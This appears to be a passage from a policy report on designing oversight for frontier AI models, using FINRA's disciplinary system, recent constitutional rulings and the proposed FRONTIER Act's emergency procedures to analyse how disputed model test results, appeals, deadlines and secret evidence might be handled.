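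At a hearing, the two industry panelists can outvote the hearing officer. That officer works for FINRA but not for its enforcement department, and only FINRA's chief executive can dismiss a hearing officer. The enforcement lawyers must start giving the firm their documents within 21 days after it answers the complaint, but they can withhold some material, including anything that would reveal an investigative technique.

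### Alpine Securities

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, has been through almost every stage. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA filed its complaint in 2019, accusing the firm of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered that Alpine be expelled, pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, and stop the violations.

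Alpine's appeal to the NAC put the expulsion on hold, but the order to stop remained in force. In April 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of breaking that order more than 35,000 times and began a second, faster case to expel it. Firms have no right to appeal to the NAC in these expedited cases, although a NAC subcommittee can choose to review the decision. At the time, an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it.

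In the original case, the NAC took about three years to decide. It upheld the expulsion but cut the restitution to $802,678, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*. The NAC can also increase a penalty, so appealing to it risks a harsher one. The SEC can only uphold, reduce or cancel a penalty, or send the case back.

Alpine applied for SEC review on 7 April 2025 and filed its opening brief that July. On 1 December the SEC granted another extension in its *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025). By June 2026, fourteen months after the application, the SEC's docket for *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471* listed only scheduling orders. Alpine had asked for some of the extra time, so the SEC did not cause all of the delay.

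### Customer claims and power-grid penalties

FINRA also runs an arbitration service, separate from its disciplinary process. An investor who has lost money can use it to seek compensation from a broker, and arbitrators decide the claim if the two sides don't settle. FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics* records 2,010 new cases from January to September 2026, of which 1,394 came from customers. Cases took 13.8 months on average. About 69% of customer cases settle, according to FINRA's *Resolution and Results for Customers*. The loser can't appeal to the NAC or the SEC, and a court can overturn an award only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias.

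The electricity industry's NERC has a shorter route to its government supervisor, FERC. One of NERC's regional partners proposes a penalty, which the company can contest at a hearing and then appeal within NERC. NERC sends the penalty and the record to FERC, and the penalty can't take effect until at least 31 days later. During the first 30 days, the company can ask for review or FERC can start one itself. If neither does, the penalty stands, so FERC can review every case but doesn't have to write a decision in most of them. A request for review doesn't suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. After a review, FERC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty, and the company can then go to a federal court of appeals.

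### How much power a private body may have

The main legal objection to FINRA's system is based on the private nondelegation doctrine, the US constitutional rule that limits the government power a private body may exercise. Voters elect the president and Congress but don't choose who runs a private company. A private body may therefore help the government regulate only if a government agency remains in control.

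The modern rule comes mostly from New Deal cases. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court said Congress could not let trade associations make law for their industries. A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for companies that objected. Congress then passed a new coal law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission. Supporters of self-regulatory organizations (SROs) still rely on that case.

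Recent cases about horseracing have tested how much control the government needs over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that the law was unconstitutional because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks.

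The Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking system in 2024 but struck down the enforcement system. The authority could demand records, search premises and impose fines before the FTC had any real say, and the judges did not think later review was enough. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits had sided with the authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three courts' decisions and told them to reconsider. The rulings are no longer binding, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning is still a warning to anyone designing an AI body, because a private inspector who could demand a developer's records and run its models would have powers much like those the court objected to.

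Alpine's case led to a narrower ruling that still stands. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine in the expedited case without government review. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business immediately, and a later victory at the SEC might not have revived it. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, the court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits of the decision or the deadline to seek review had passed. The court let the rest of the expedited case continue, though Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole proceeding.

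In June 2025, FINRA changed its rules to apply the same delay to expulsions in ordinary cases, cancellations of membership, and decisions that stop a disqualified firm from remaining a member (Federal Register, 2025). A firm doesn't get the delay if it ignores the complaint or skips the appeal to the NAC. Individuals don't get it either, so a broker's bar can still take effect before the SEC has considered the case, unless the SEC agrees to suspend it. FINRA barred far more people than it expelled firms in 2024, so the change doesn't help most of those who face its harshest sanctions.

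Also in June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The Trump administration had urged the Court to decline, arguing that the case was at too early a stage. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* points out that the administration did not defend FINRA's constitutional structure.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided the same month, was more encouraging for supporters of self-regulation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from phone companies to subsidize service in poor and rural areas, and a private company calculates how much the program needs. Six justices upheld the arrangement because the FCC makes the final decision. Under the FCC's rules, the company's figures count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The government can therefore have control without writing a decision each time, at least when the private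 body does calculations under rules the agency has already set.

Alpine's wider challenge then went back to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. Howell found that FINRA was subordinate to the SEC, which can review its disciplinary decisions and rewrite its rules. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

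FINRA still faces other legal challenges, including a suit that Boustead Securities and others filed in Delaware in April 2026 to stop a FINRA case against them. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) explains their argument that a public complaint can cut a firm off from the market before any SEC review. An AI developer could argue the same about a published finding that its model was unsafe, because customers might leave long before anyone heard an appeal. But publishing a finding is less coercive than banning a model, and courts may be reluctant to treat customers' reactions as a government penalty.

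### The right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks fines for securities fraud, it must sue in federal court, where the defendant can have a jury. Until then, the SEC could bring such cases before its own judges. The Court reasoned that juries had always decided fraud lawsuits and that the fines were meant to punish.

People whom FINRA has disciplined now claim the same right to a jury trial, so far without success. Eric Smith, a consultant whom FINRA had barred and ordered to pay $130,000 in restitution, took his claim to the Sixth Circuit. The court rejected it on procedural grounds in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026). One issue was whether he had raised his arguments with the SEC first, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Howell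 did not decide Alpine's jury claim either, ruling that it belonged in a court of appeals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). In another broker's case, a judge in North Carolina left the constitutional questions to the Fourth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026).

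*Jarkesy* would probably cause more trouble for an AI body's supervisor than for the body itself, because Thomas would have the supervisor, a government agency, impose the large fines. If it fined a developer for lying about a test result, the case would look a lot like fraud, and the developer could demand a jury. A fine for failing a technical safety standard might not require one. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace-safety rules, and in *Jarkesy* it distinguished that case without overruling it.

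Lawmakers could avoid the problem by having the supervisor sue in federal court for any large fine, though this would be slow. *Jarkesy* would not normally affect a hold on a model's release, because a hold isn't a fine.

### Presidential control

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's rule that the president could dismiss members of the FTC only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar limits at dozens of other agencies, including FERC, now look precarious. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection in a separate case that day.

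Congress therefore probably can't create an AI supervisor that is independent of the president. The president could pressure the supervisor to approve a penalty against an unpopular developer or reject a penalty against a friendly one. So Thomas relies on the SRO's private board for independence, since the president could not dismiss its members.

The board's independence is also open to challenge. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it has no properly appointed officers. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, people with significant power to carry out federal law must be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior officers without Senate confirmation. FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce federal securities law and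 write rules, and none of them was appointed in any of these ways. The foundation made this argument in the summer of 2026 in a filing in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the foundation is right, an AI version of FINRA would be unlawful for the same reason.

SEC review wouldn't solve that problem, because someone who needs a government appointment still needs one even if an agency checks their work. Howell held that FINRA's people are not government officers, because FINRA is a private organization whose predecessor began in 1939 without government intervention.

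An AI body could find it harder to rely on that history, especially if Congress named its first independent governors. In *Lebron* (1995) the Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, because a statute had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its board. A one-time choice of governors wouldn't meet that test by itself, but it would make the body look less private. Recognizing an existing association such as the Frontier Model Forum, as Thomas first proposed, would be closer to what happened with FINRA.

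If a court decided that the governors were government officers, they could also lose their protection from dismissal. The Court reasoned in *Slaughter* that the president must be able to remove officers who exercise executive power, which it said includes making binding rules and judging violations. Thomas's board would do both. An AI SRO's independence therefore depends heavily on courts continuing to treat bodies like FINRA as private.

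### Does government review solve the problem?

The Cato Institute argues that Congress can't simply copy FINRA. An AI version might write standards, inspect developers, judge disputes, impose fines and block releases, and each power raises different constitutional questions. Combining them in one private body would invite close supervision, which Cato expects would slow the body down. Most brokers can't realistically operate without belonging to FINRA, and a law that required certification before release would give an AI body similar power over developers.

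Defenders accept that the government must make the final decision, but think it can do so without doing all the work itself. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer argues that a private body could test models, investigate failures and recommend action, while a federal supervisor reviewed serious sanctions before they took effect. He would also make membership voluntary at first, and calls compulsory membership "the constitutional hinge". A developer that can refuse to join has much less reason to complain that a private body exercises government power over it.

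Howell's decision supports the defenders on nondelegation, but it came from one trial judge and the firm plans to appeal. Howell also relied on the SEC's power to review almost everything FINRA does. Dochtor Kennedy, whose firm represents brokers, told Financial Planning that this review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record FINRA compiled and brokers have fewer chances to present evidence than they would in court.

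An AI supervisor could face the same problem. In the pathogen model example, the developer objected that the experts had access that no customer would have. A supervisor that read only the SRO's report could not tell whether that access had made a difference. To review the decision properly, it would need staff to examine the logs and perhaps repeat the attack without that access.

### What an AI body could decide on its own

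The court rulings suggest where an AI body's legal position would be strong and where it would be weak, but they don't give a complete list of which decisions need government approval.

| Decision | Does the government need to approve it first? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing voluntary guidance | No | It binds nobody |
| Adopting a binding standard or pass mark | Yes | *Sunshine Anthracite* |
| Running a test under an approved standard | Probably not | The body is applying a rule that the government has approved |
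| Demanding private records or access to a model | Unsettled | The Fifth Circuit's objection in the horseracing case |
| Ordering extra tests or a small fine | Probably not, if the developer can get prompt review | The D.C. Circuit distinguished expulsion from lesser sanctions |
| Expelling a developer from a compulsory body | Yes | *Alpine* |
| Withdrawing a model already on sale | Probably yes | It could do as much harm as an expulsion |
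| Refusing to let a new model go on sale | Unsettled | The developer has not yet lost an existing product |

The last of these matters most for a body that checks models before release. Alpine already had customers when FINRA tried to expel it. A new brokerage firm, by contrast, can't open until FINRA admits it, and FINRA's 2025 rule change didn't affect new applicants. A developer waiting for its first approval is in a similar position, so the body could argue that it is only declining to grant permission. But a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model could reply that a private body is keeping it out of the market, and that the government has to control that kind of power.

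Cato would have the government make any decision to compel disclosure, impose sanctions, suspend a model or exclude a developer, or would delay the decision until an agency had reviewed it. That goes further than the courts have required, since FINRA already demands records and imposes fines without getting the SEC's approval each time. It would also be the safest choice for a new body that expected strong legal challenges from large developers.

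For standards, the delay would depend on the form of approval. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule, but it can extend that to 240. Hassabis wants to update AI tests about every three months. A 45-day review would take half of that time, and a 240-day review would finish after the next two updates were due. If the supervisor had 14 days to object, and its silence counted as approval, the body could keep to Hassabis's schedule. *Consumers' Research* makes approval by silence easier to defend, though a pass mark for dangerous abilities involves more judgment than the FCC's budget figures.

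The supervisor could also approve a method once and let the body update the details. For example, it might approve a rule that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks, along with a procedure for writing the tasks. The body could then replace the tasks every week, but it would need the supervisor's approval to lower the limit to 40%. Developers could still argue that harder or easier tasks had changed the standard, so the procedure would need to keep the difficulty steady.

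Blocking a model is harder to do quickly. If the supervisor took as long as the SEC has taken over Alpine, a safe model could be out of date before its developer won the case. If the block took effect only after the review, an unsafe model might be on sale for more than a year. Cato Institute proposals for avoiding such delays include fixed deadlines for agency review and a designated federal court for appeals. The workload should be manageable, because an AI body with a dozen members would bring far fewer cases than FINRA. The supervisor would still need technical staff ready to examine a model at short notice.

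In an emergency, the supervisor could issue the order itself, using the SRO's evidence. This would avoid the private nondelegation problem, because a government agency would make the decision. The SRO could still save time by having its tests ready, but getting a dangerous model off the market quickly would depend on the government.

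## How would a disputed finding about an AI model be settled?

None of the 2026 proposals fully explains how to settle an ordinary disagreement about a model, such as whether it solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure, with deadlines and a hearing, but it applies only to emergencies. The other proposals name one way to settle disputes, or a few options, but leave out most of the rules that would decide a case.

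### The routes on offer

Google proposes giving developers a chance to fix problems before an audit report becomes final, but a developer that thinks the auditor is wrong would still have nobody to appeal to.

Thomas would send a contested finding to a settlement process meant to fix the problem rather than punish the developer. Formal adjudication would be for the rare cases the two sides could not settle. The developer could then appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Thomas sets no time limits. If each of these five stages took two months, the dispute would last ten months.

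His board would also include people from rival companies, some of which would gain from a competitor's delay. The SRO could avoid this conflict by letting only independent governors hear appeals.

Under Anthropic's proposal, lawmakers could either let the agency impose a remedy, which the developer could challenge through expedited court review, or require the agency to sue for any remedy. For imminent catastrophic risks, the courts could fast-track the agency's lawsuit, or the agency could impose a provisional remedy that ended after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic does not suggest how long that period should be.

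It matters a good deal which side has to sue. If the developer does, the restriction normally stays in force while the judge considers the case, but if the agency does, customers can normally keep using the model in the meantime.

| Proposal | What a developer that disagrees can do first | Who has the last word | The model during the dispute | If officials are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Respond before the report is final | Not specified | Can go on sale | Not specified |
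| OpenAI | Publish a response to CAISI's findings | The developer | Can go on sale once CAISI has finished | The developer may release it |
| Thomas | Enter the settlement process | A federal court | Stays unreleased | Not specified |
| Anthropic, if the agency must sue | Defend itself in court | A court | Stays available unless there is a provisional remedy | A provisional remedy ends |
| FRONTIER Act, emergencies only | Ask for a hearing within 10 days | The federal courts in Washington | Suspended or restricted | A provisional order ends by day 45 |

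### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the US House of Representatives would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A borderline test score would not normally qualify, so most disputes would not reach this procedure.

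The Secretary would have to put the facts and reasons in writing and apply any methods the department had published for judging such risks. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or means of access. It would have to state what would end the restriction and describe any corrections that could remove the danger.

In urgent cases, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time.

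| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision, if the developer waited until day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, if it has not already done so |
| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 ends, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

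At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The Secretary could choose a hearing officer to conduct the hearing but would still decide the outcome, so the developer would be asking the official who had restricted its model to reverse the order.

The developer could go to the federal district court in Washington only after the Secretary had issued a final order. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but the restriction would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Either side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment.

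If the Secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, no court could review whether the order had been justified. Courts could still hear a claim that this part of the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. The order that took Fable 5 offline lasted about 19 days, so a similar order could begin and end without any judge examining the evidence. Congress could fix this by letting the developer challenge a provisional order in court after, say, 14 days.

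Anyone who willfully broke an emergency order could face a criminal fine of up to $1 million, ten years in prison, or both, on top of the civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed the procedure. The bill would have made it harder to use export controls against Fable 5, but officials could have argued that it didn't apply because their purpose was to keep the technology from China.

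The procedure is unlikely to become law soon. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit in September to a date for a committee vote and said the vote might not come until 2027.

### A disputed score, with dates

The earlier 54-versus-46 dispute was over whether a model solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks and so needs extra safeguards. If Congress gave ordinary disputes the same deadlines as the FRONTIER Act's emergency hearings, that dispute might go like this.

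| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer submits the model, and a 30-day review begins |
| 15 March | The model solves 54 of the examiner's 100 tasks |
| 22 March | The model solves 46 of the developer's 100 tasks |
| 31 March | The examiner finds that the developer can't release the model without extra safeguards |
| 10 April | The developer requests a hearing on the last possible day |
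| 10 May | The hearing officer upholds the finding |
| 17 May | The developer sues |
| 27 May | The court sets a schedule |
| 30 July | The judge upholds the finding |
| 29 August | Last day for the developer to appeal |

The bill sets no deadline for the judgment, so 30 July is a guess. By then the developer has waited 121 days since the finding. If the new model would have brought in $18.5 million a day, as in the earlier example about fines, it has lost about $2.2 billion in sales.

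Nobody has tested the model again in the four months from March to July. The hearing officer and the judge have considered only whether the examiner's conclusion was justified, so nobody knows more about the model than they did in March.

The developer could add the safeguards, release the model and continue the appeal in the hope of removing them later. This makes sense unless the safeguards would block many legitimate requests or take months to build.

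### Should the model stay unreleased during the appeal?

Either choice can be a mistake. Holding the model is a costly error if the finding is wrong, and releasing it is a dangerous one if the finding is right. Holding it is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the finding is right, H is the expected harm from releasing the model during the appeal if the finding is right, and C is the cost of the delay if the finding is wrong. Rearranged, this means holding the model whenever p is greater than C/(H + C).

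Suppose an appeal takes 30 days, and holding the model back for that time costs $550 million if the finding is wrong. If the finding is right, releasing the model carries a 1-in-100 chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster during those 30 days, an expected harm of $1 billion. Holding the model is then better if the finding is more than about 35% likely to be right. If the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000, the expected harm falls to $100 million, and the finding would have to be more than about 85% likely to be right to justify holding the model.

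In the disputed test, the model solved 100 of 200 tasks. Someone with no other evidence would estimate about a 50% chance that it solves more than half of all such tasks. That chance is high enough to justify holding back the model in the first case but not in the second. The right choice therefore depends on the chance of a disaster, which nobody can measure well.

If the danger and the cost both grow steadily with time, the length of the appeal doesn't change this choice, because a 60-day appeal doubles both compared with a 30-day one. A shorter appeal is still better because it limits the damage from either mistake.

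This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models. People would keep their copies of the weights, so the harm would continue long after the appeal ended, while the only drawback of waiting would still be the delay. Lawmakers could therefore require a developer to hold back the weights until the dispute was over, and allow more flexibility for a model that stays on the developer's own servers.

A limited release would often be better than a full release or none. The developer could offer the model only to customers it had vetted, or release it to everyone but switch off the disputed ability for those it hadn't vetted. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders imposing such limits.

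Developers also lose sales to rivals during a delay, but society doesn't necessarily lose when they do. A reviewer who counted all those lost sales as a harm of the delay would release too many models. The reviewer should still count what customers lose by waiting, which could be considerable if the model helps hospitals or finds flaws in software.

### What if the checker misses its deadline?

OpenAI would let the developer release its model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time, so the 54-versus-46 dispute might never arise. If CAISI had tested the model but not finished its report by 31 March, the developer could release it on 1 April, even if the draft report recommended more safeguards.

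A rule that let a late checker hold back a model indefinitely would be unfair to developers. An agency short of staff could block releases without finding anything wrong, and officials could delay a developer they disliked without giving a reason that a court could review.

In the United States, a company can normally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it submits its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects. But it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target date for a decision. Early trials expose a limited number of supervised volunteers to the drug, while selling it could expose millions of people.

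An AI body could copy this distinction. When the 30 days ran out, the developer could offer the model to a small group of vetted customers. The checker would get one extension of perhaps 15 days before a public release, provided it published the reason for the delay. If it missed the second deadline, the supervisor would have to decide within a few days. Time the checker spends waiting for documents should not count toward the deadlines, since a developer could otherwise use up the checker's time by answering slowly.

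Under the FRONTIER Act, a late decision works against the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing is decided and while the provisional order is still in force. If the decision comes after day 45, the provisional order has already ended, and the Secretary can't impose a similar one without materially different facts. Officials would have a strong reason to be punctual, but the public would bear the risk if they were late in a complicated case.

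### Who has to prove the case?

In the disputed test, whichever side has to prove its case loses, because both scores are too close to the pass mark of half the tasks. The examiner can't show with 95% confidence that the model solves more than half, and the developer can't show with the same confidence that it solves half or fewer.

There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer before a first release, because it has the model, the records and the computing power to run more tests. Drug companies likewise have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. But a developer might run many tests and report only the favorable results, so the rules would have to make it disclose them all.

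This burden would be very hard to meet for standards that nobody knows how to measure. If Anthropic had needed to prove that the risk from misaligned models was low, for example, it could have failed METR's October review, even though METR thought the risk was probably low. Lawmakers could put the burden on developers for standards with a clear test, and on the checker for broader judgments about risk.

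The government should normally have to justify taking a model off the market, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. The bill requires "adequate evidence" but doesn't define it. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a company from government work, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read the bill the same way, the Secretary would not have to show that the danger was more likely than not. That standard is defensible for an emergency lasting a few weeks, but too weak for a ban lasting months.

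### Do the reviewers decide the science again?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the district court would check only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable, rather than decide for itself what the evidence shows. If the Secretary had considered both the examiner's score and the developer's, and explained why the examiner's was more reliable, the judge would probably uphold the order even if another expert could reasonably have preferred the developer's.

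Few judges can assess how well someone has tested an AI model, so they have good reason to be cautious. But this caution makes sense only if someone qualified has already reviewed the finding afresh. Under the bill, the only review before the case reaches a judge is a hearing run by the department that issued the order.

The FDA gives scientists more of the work of settling disputes. A drug company that disagrees with a scientific decision first asks the division that made it to reconsider. The company can then file a formal dispute resolution request with the next official up, and continue level by level to the head of the drug center. The FDA aims to respond to each request within 30 days, though it may respond by asking for more information or saying that it plans to consult outside experts. The drug stays off the market in the meantime.

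The senior official can reach a different scientific conclusion but must base it on the evidence the division had. A company with new data has to take it back to the division. This rule keeps companies from using an appeal as a second application, and it makes the 30-day target realistic.

Under the FDA's approach, a senior scientist would give the developer an answer about the disputed score by 10 May. The scientist could recognize that neither test settled the question, while a judge checking whether the decision was unreasonable might not. But the FDA's rule against new evidence would suit AI models poorly. A new test of an AI model may take days, rather than the years a new drug trial can take, so arguing about the old results would be wasteful when the reviewer could order a better test.

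An AI supervisor would also struggle to provide so many levels of review. The FDA has thousands of scientific staff, so it can usually find a qualified official who did not make the original decision. CAISI has roughly 30 people, and most of those with the right expertise might already have worked on the model. CAISI would need outside reviewers for at least some appeals.

### Ways to settle the technical point quickly

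The best method depends on why the two sides disagree. If chance could explain the difference, as it could with scores of 54 and 46, they need a larger test. The checker could keep a reserve of tasks that neither side had used and run the model on 1,200 of them. If the model solved 648, or 54%, the plausible success rates would range from about 51% to 57%, all above the pass mark. In the earlier illustration, the finding would then be more than 99% likely to be right, and holding the model would be the better choice in both cases.

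If the developer requested this test on 10 April and it took a week, a decision could come by 21 April, three weeks after the original finding. The delay would cost less than $400 million in sales instead of $2.2 billion.

Building the reserve would be expensive. If the tasks were as long as the 16-hour ones in the earlier estimate, 1,200 of them would take 30 people about a year to build. Short tasks would be much cheaper. The checker would also have to replace tasks that leaked, because a developer could train its next model to solve them.

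A retest should not simply give the developer another chance to get lucky. If extra safeguards are required for models that score above 50%, a model that really solves 54% of tasks would still have about a 24% chance of scoring 50 or less on a 100-task test and being exempted. If every score above 50 led to a second 100-task test that replaced the first, the chance of exemption would rise to about 42%. A 1,200-task retest would hardly raise it, because such a model would almost never score 50% or less on so many tasks. Both sides should also agree in advance to accept the retest result.

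Charging for retests, as Thomas would for open-weight models that failed, could discourage hopeless appeals, with a refund for developers that won.

If the examiner allowed ten attempts per task and the developer allowed one, a larger test would not settle their dispute. A second evaluator could settle it by repeating the test under conditions both sides had agreed on in writing beforehand. The supervisor should choose the evaluator at random so that neither side could pick a friendly one, although only three or four might be qualified. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. The developer could ask for one but would have no right to it, and the bill doesn't require a different organization to conduct it.

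Other disputes are about what a test means. In the pathogen example, the developer objects that the testers who broke its safeguards had access that no customer would have. Repeating the attack would show only that it still worked. A standing panel of experts could decide whether a real attacker might get similar access, or whether the testers would have succeeded without it. If the supervisor had already checked the panelists for conflicts of interest and obtained their security clearances, three of them could hear a case within days. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels, but only to advise on auditors' licenses.

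Developers could adopt some of these methods without waiting for Congress. Stan reports that six companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, and they could include a retest clause in the contracts. Without one, a company's own board committee would settle any disagreement with the auditor.

### How to handle secret evidence

A dispute over a frontier model may involve classified intelligence, a working method of attack or the developer's trade secrets. The developer still needs to know enough about the evidence to respond to it. Anthropic says it had to guess the basis for the Fable 5 order.

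The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give the developer all the information behind an emergency order, and the hearing clause makes no exception for classified material. An intelligence agency might then refuse to let the Secretary rely on its best evidence, which could make a justified order look weak. The bill does allow the Secretary to redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex.

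Courts have accepted a compromise in similar cases. *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) concerned a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. This right would be of little use to an AI developer if almost all the evidence were classified, as it could be after an NSA test.

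A better arrangement would let a few of the developer's lawyers and engineers with security clearances see the classified evidence. They could point out, for example, that the NSA had tested an old version of the safeguards. They would have to keep the details from their colleagues, so they might struggle to check a technical point with the people who built the system. The EU's draft rules have a similar problem, because only outside advisers could see the Commission's file.

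Reserved test tasks need to be kept secret from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. But the developer then couldn't object to a task that was broken or had two correct answers. A panelist could examine the tasks on the developer's behalf, and the checker could release a small sample after each dispute.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final emergency orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Officials who disagreed with redactions in an IVO's report could ask the Under Secretary for a review, a right that researchers and journalists would not have. The Under Secretary could read the full report before deciding.

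### Who may challenge a pass?

Most of the proposals let only the developer appeal, and the developer has no reason to challenge a pass. A checker can expect an appeal and perhaps a lawsuit if it wrongly fails a model, but it may face no challenge for wrongly passing one unless there is a disaster. Over time, this could make checkers lenient even if no one tried to influence them.

The supervisor is the most obvious body to correct a mistaken pass. Thomas would let it enforce the rules directly against developers, so it could act even if the SRO was satisfied. The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments, and its requirement that IVOs report outdated findings, could also expose a mistaken pass. Both designs depend on officials choosing to act. A supervisor could also routinely re-check most passes, since a dozen developers would produce few of them.

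Developers would need some certainty that a pass would last. The supervisor might be able to reopen a pass for any reason within 14 days, but after that only if new evidence appeared.

The checker's own staff may be the first to notice a mistake. The FDA lets its scientists appeal internally, and Ellis Unger, a senior official, did so in 2016 when the head of the drug center, Janet Woodcock, decided to approve eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. Unger thought the evidence that it worked was too weak. An internal board reviewed the dispute, and the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, sided with Woodcock. But the agency had to answer Unger's objections, and the public could later read both sides.

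An AI agency could give its examiners the same right, with a decision due within perhaps ten days. Anthropic's framework would similarly let outside evaluators publish their disagreement with a developer's account of the risk. But if the agency then decided not to act, the examiners probably couldn't force it to. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

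Rivals have the expertise to find mistakes and a strong motive to look for them, but they also gain from delaying a competitor. Drug companies used petitions to the FDA to delay cheaper versions of their products, and in 2007 Congress barred the agency from delaying an approval because of such a petition unless public health required it. An AI body could similarly let a model stay on sale while it checked a rival's claim, and accept the challenge only if the rival supplied a test that others could repeat. Under such a rule, Amazon's report about Fable 5 might have led to a quick retest instead of a worldwide shutdown.

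Members of the public would find it harder to sue in federal court, because they would normally have to show that a decision has injured them or is about to. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on an abortion drug because the doctors who brought it had not shown such an injury. A safety group worried about a future catastrophe could easily lose for the same reason.

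Congress could instead let anyone petition the supervisor to reopen a decision that a model passed, and require the supervisor to answer publicly within 30 days. Petitioners would need published findings, which Google's confidential audits would not provide.
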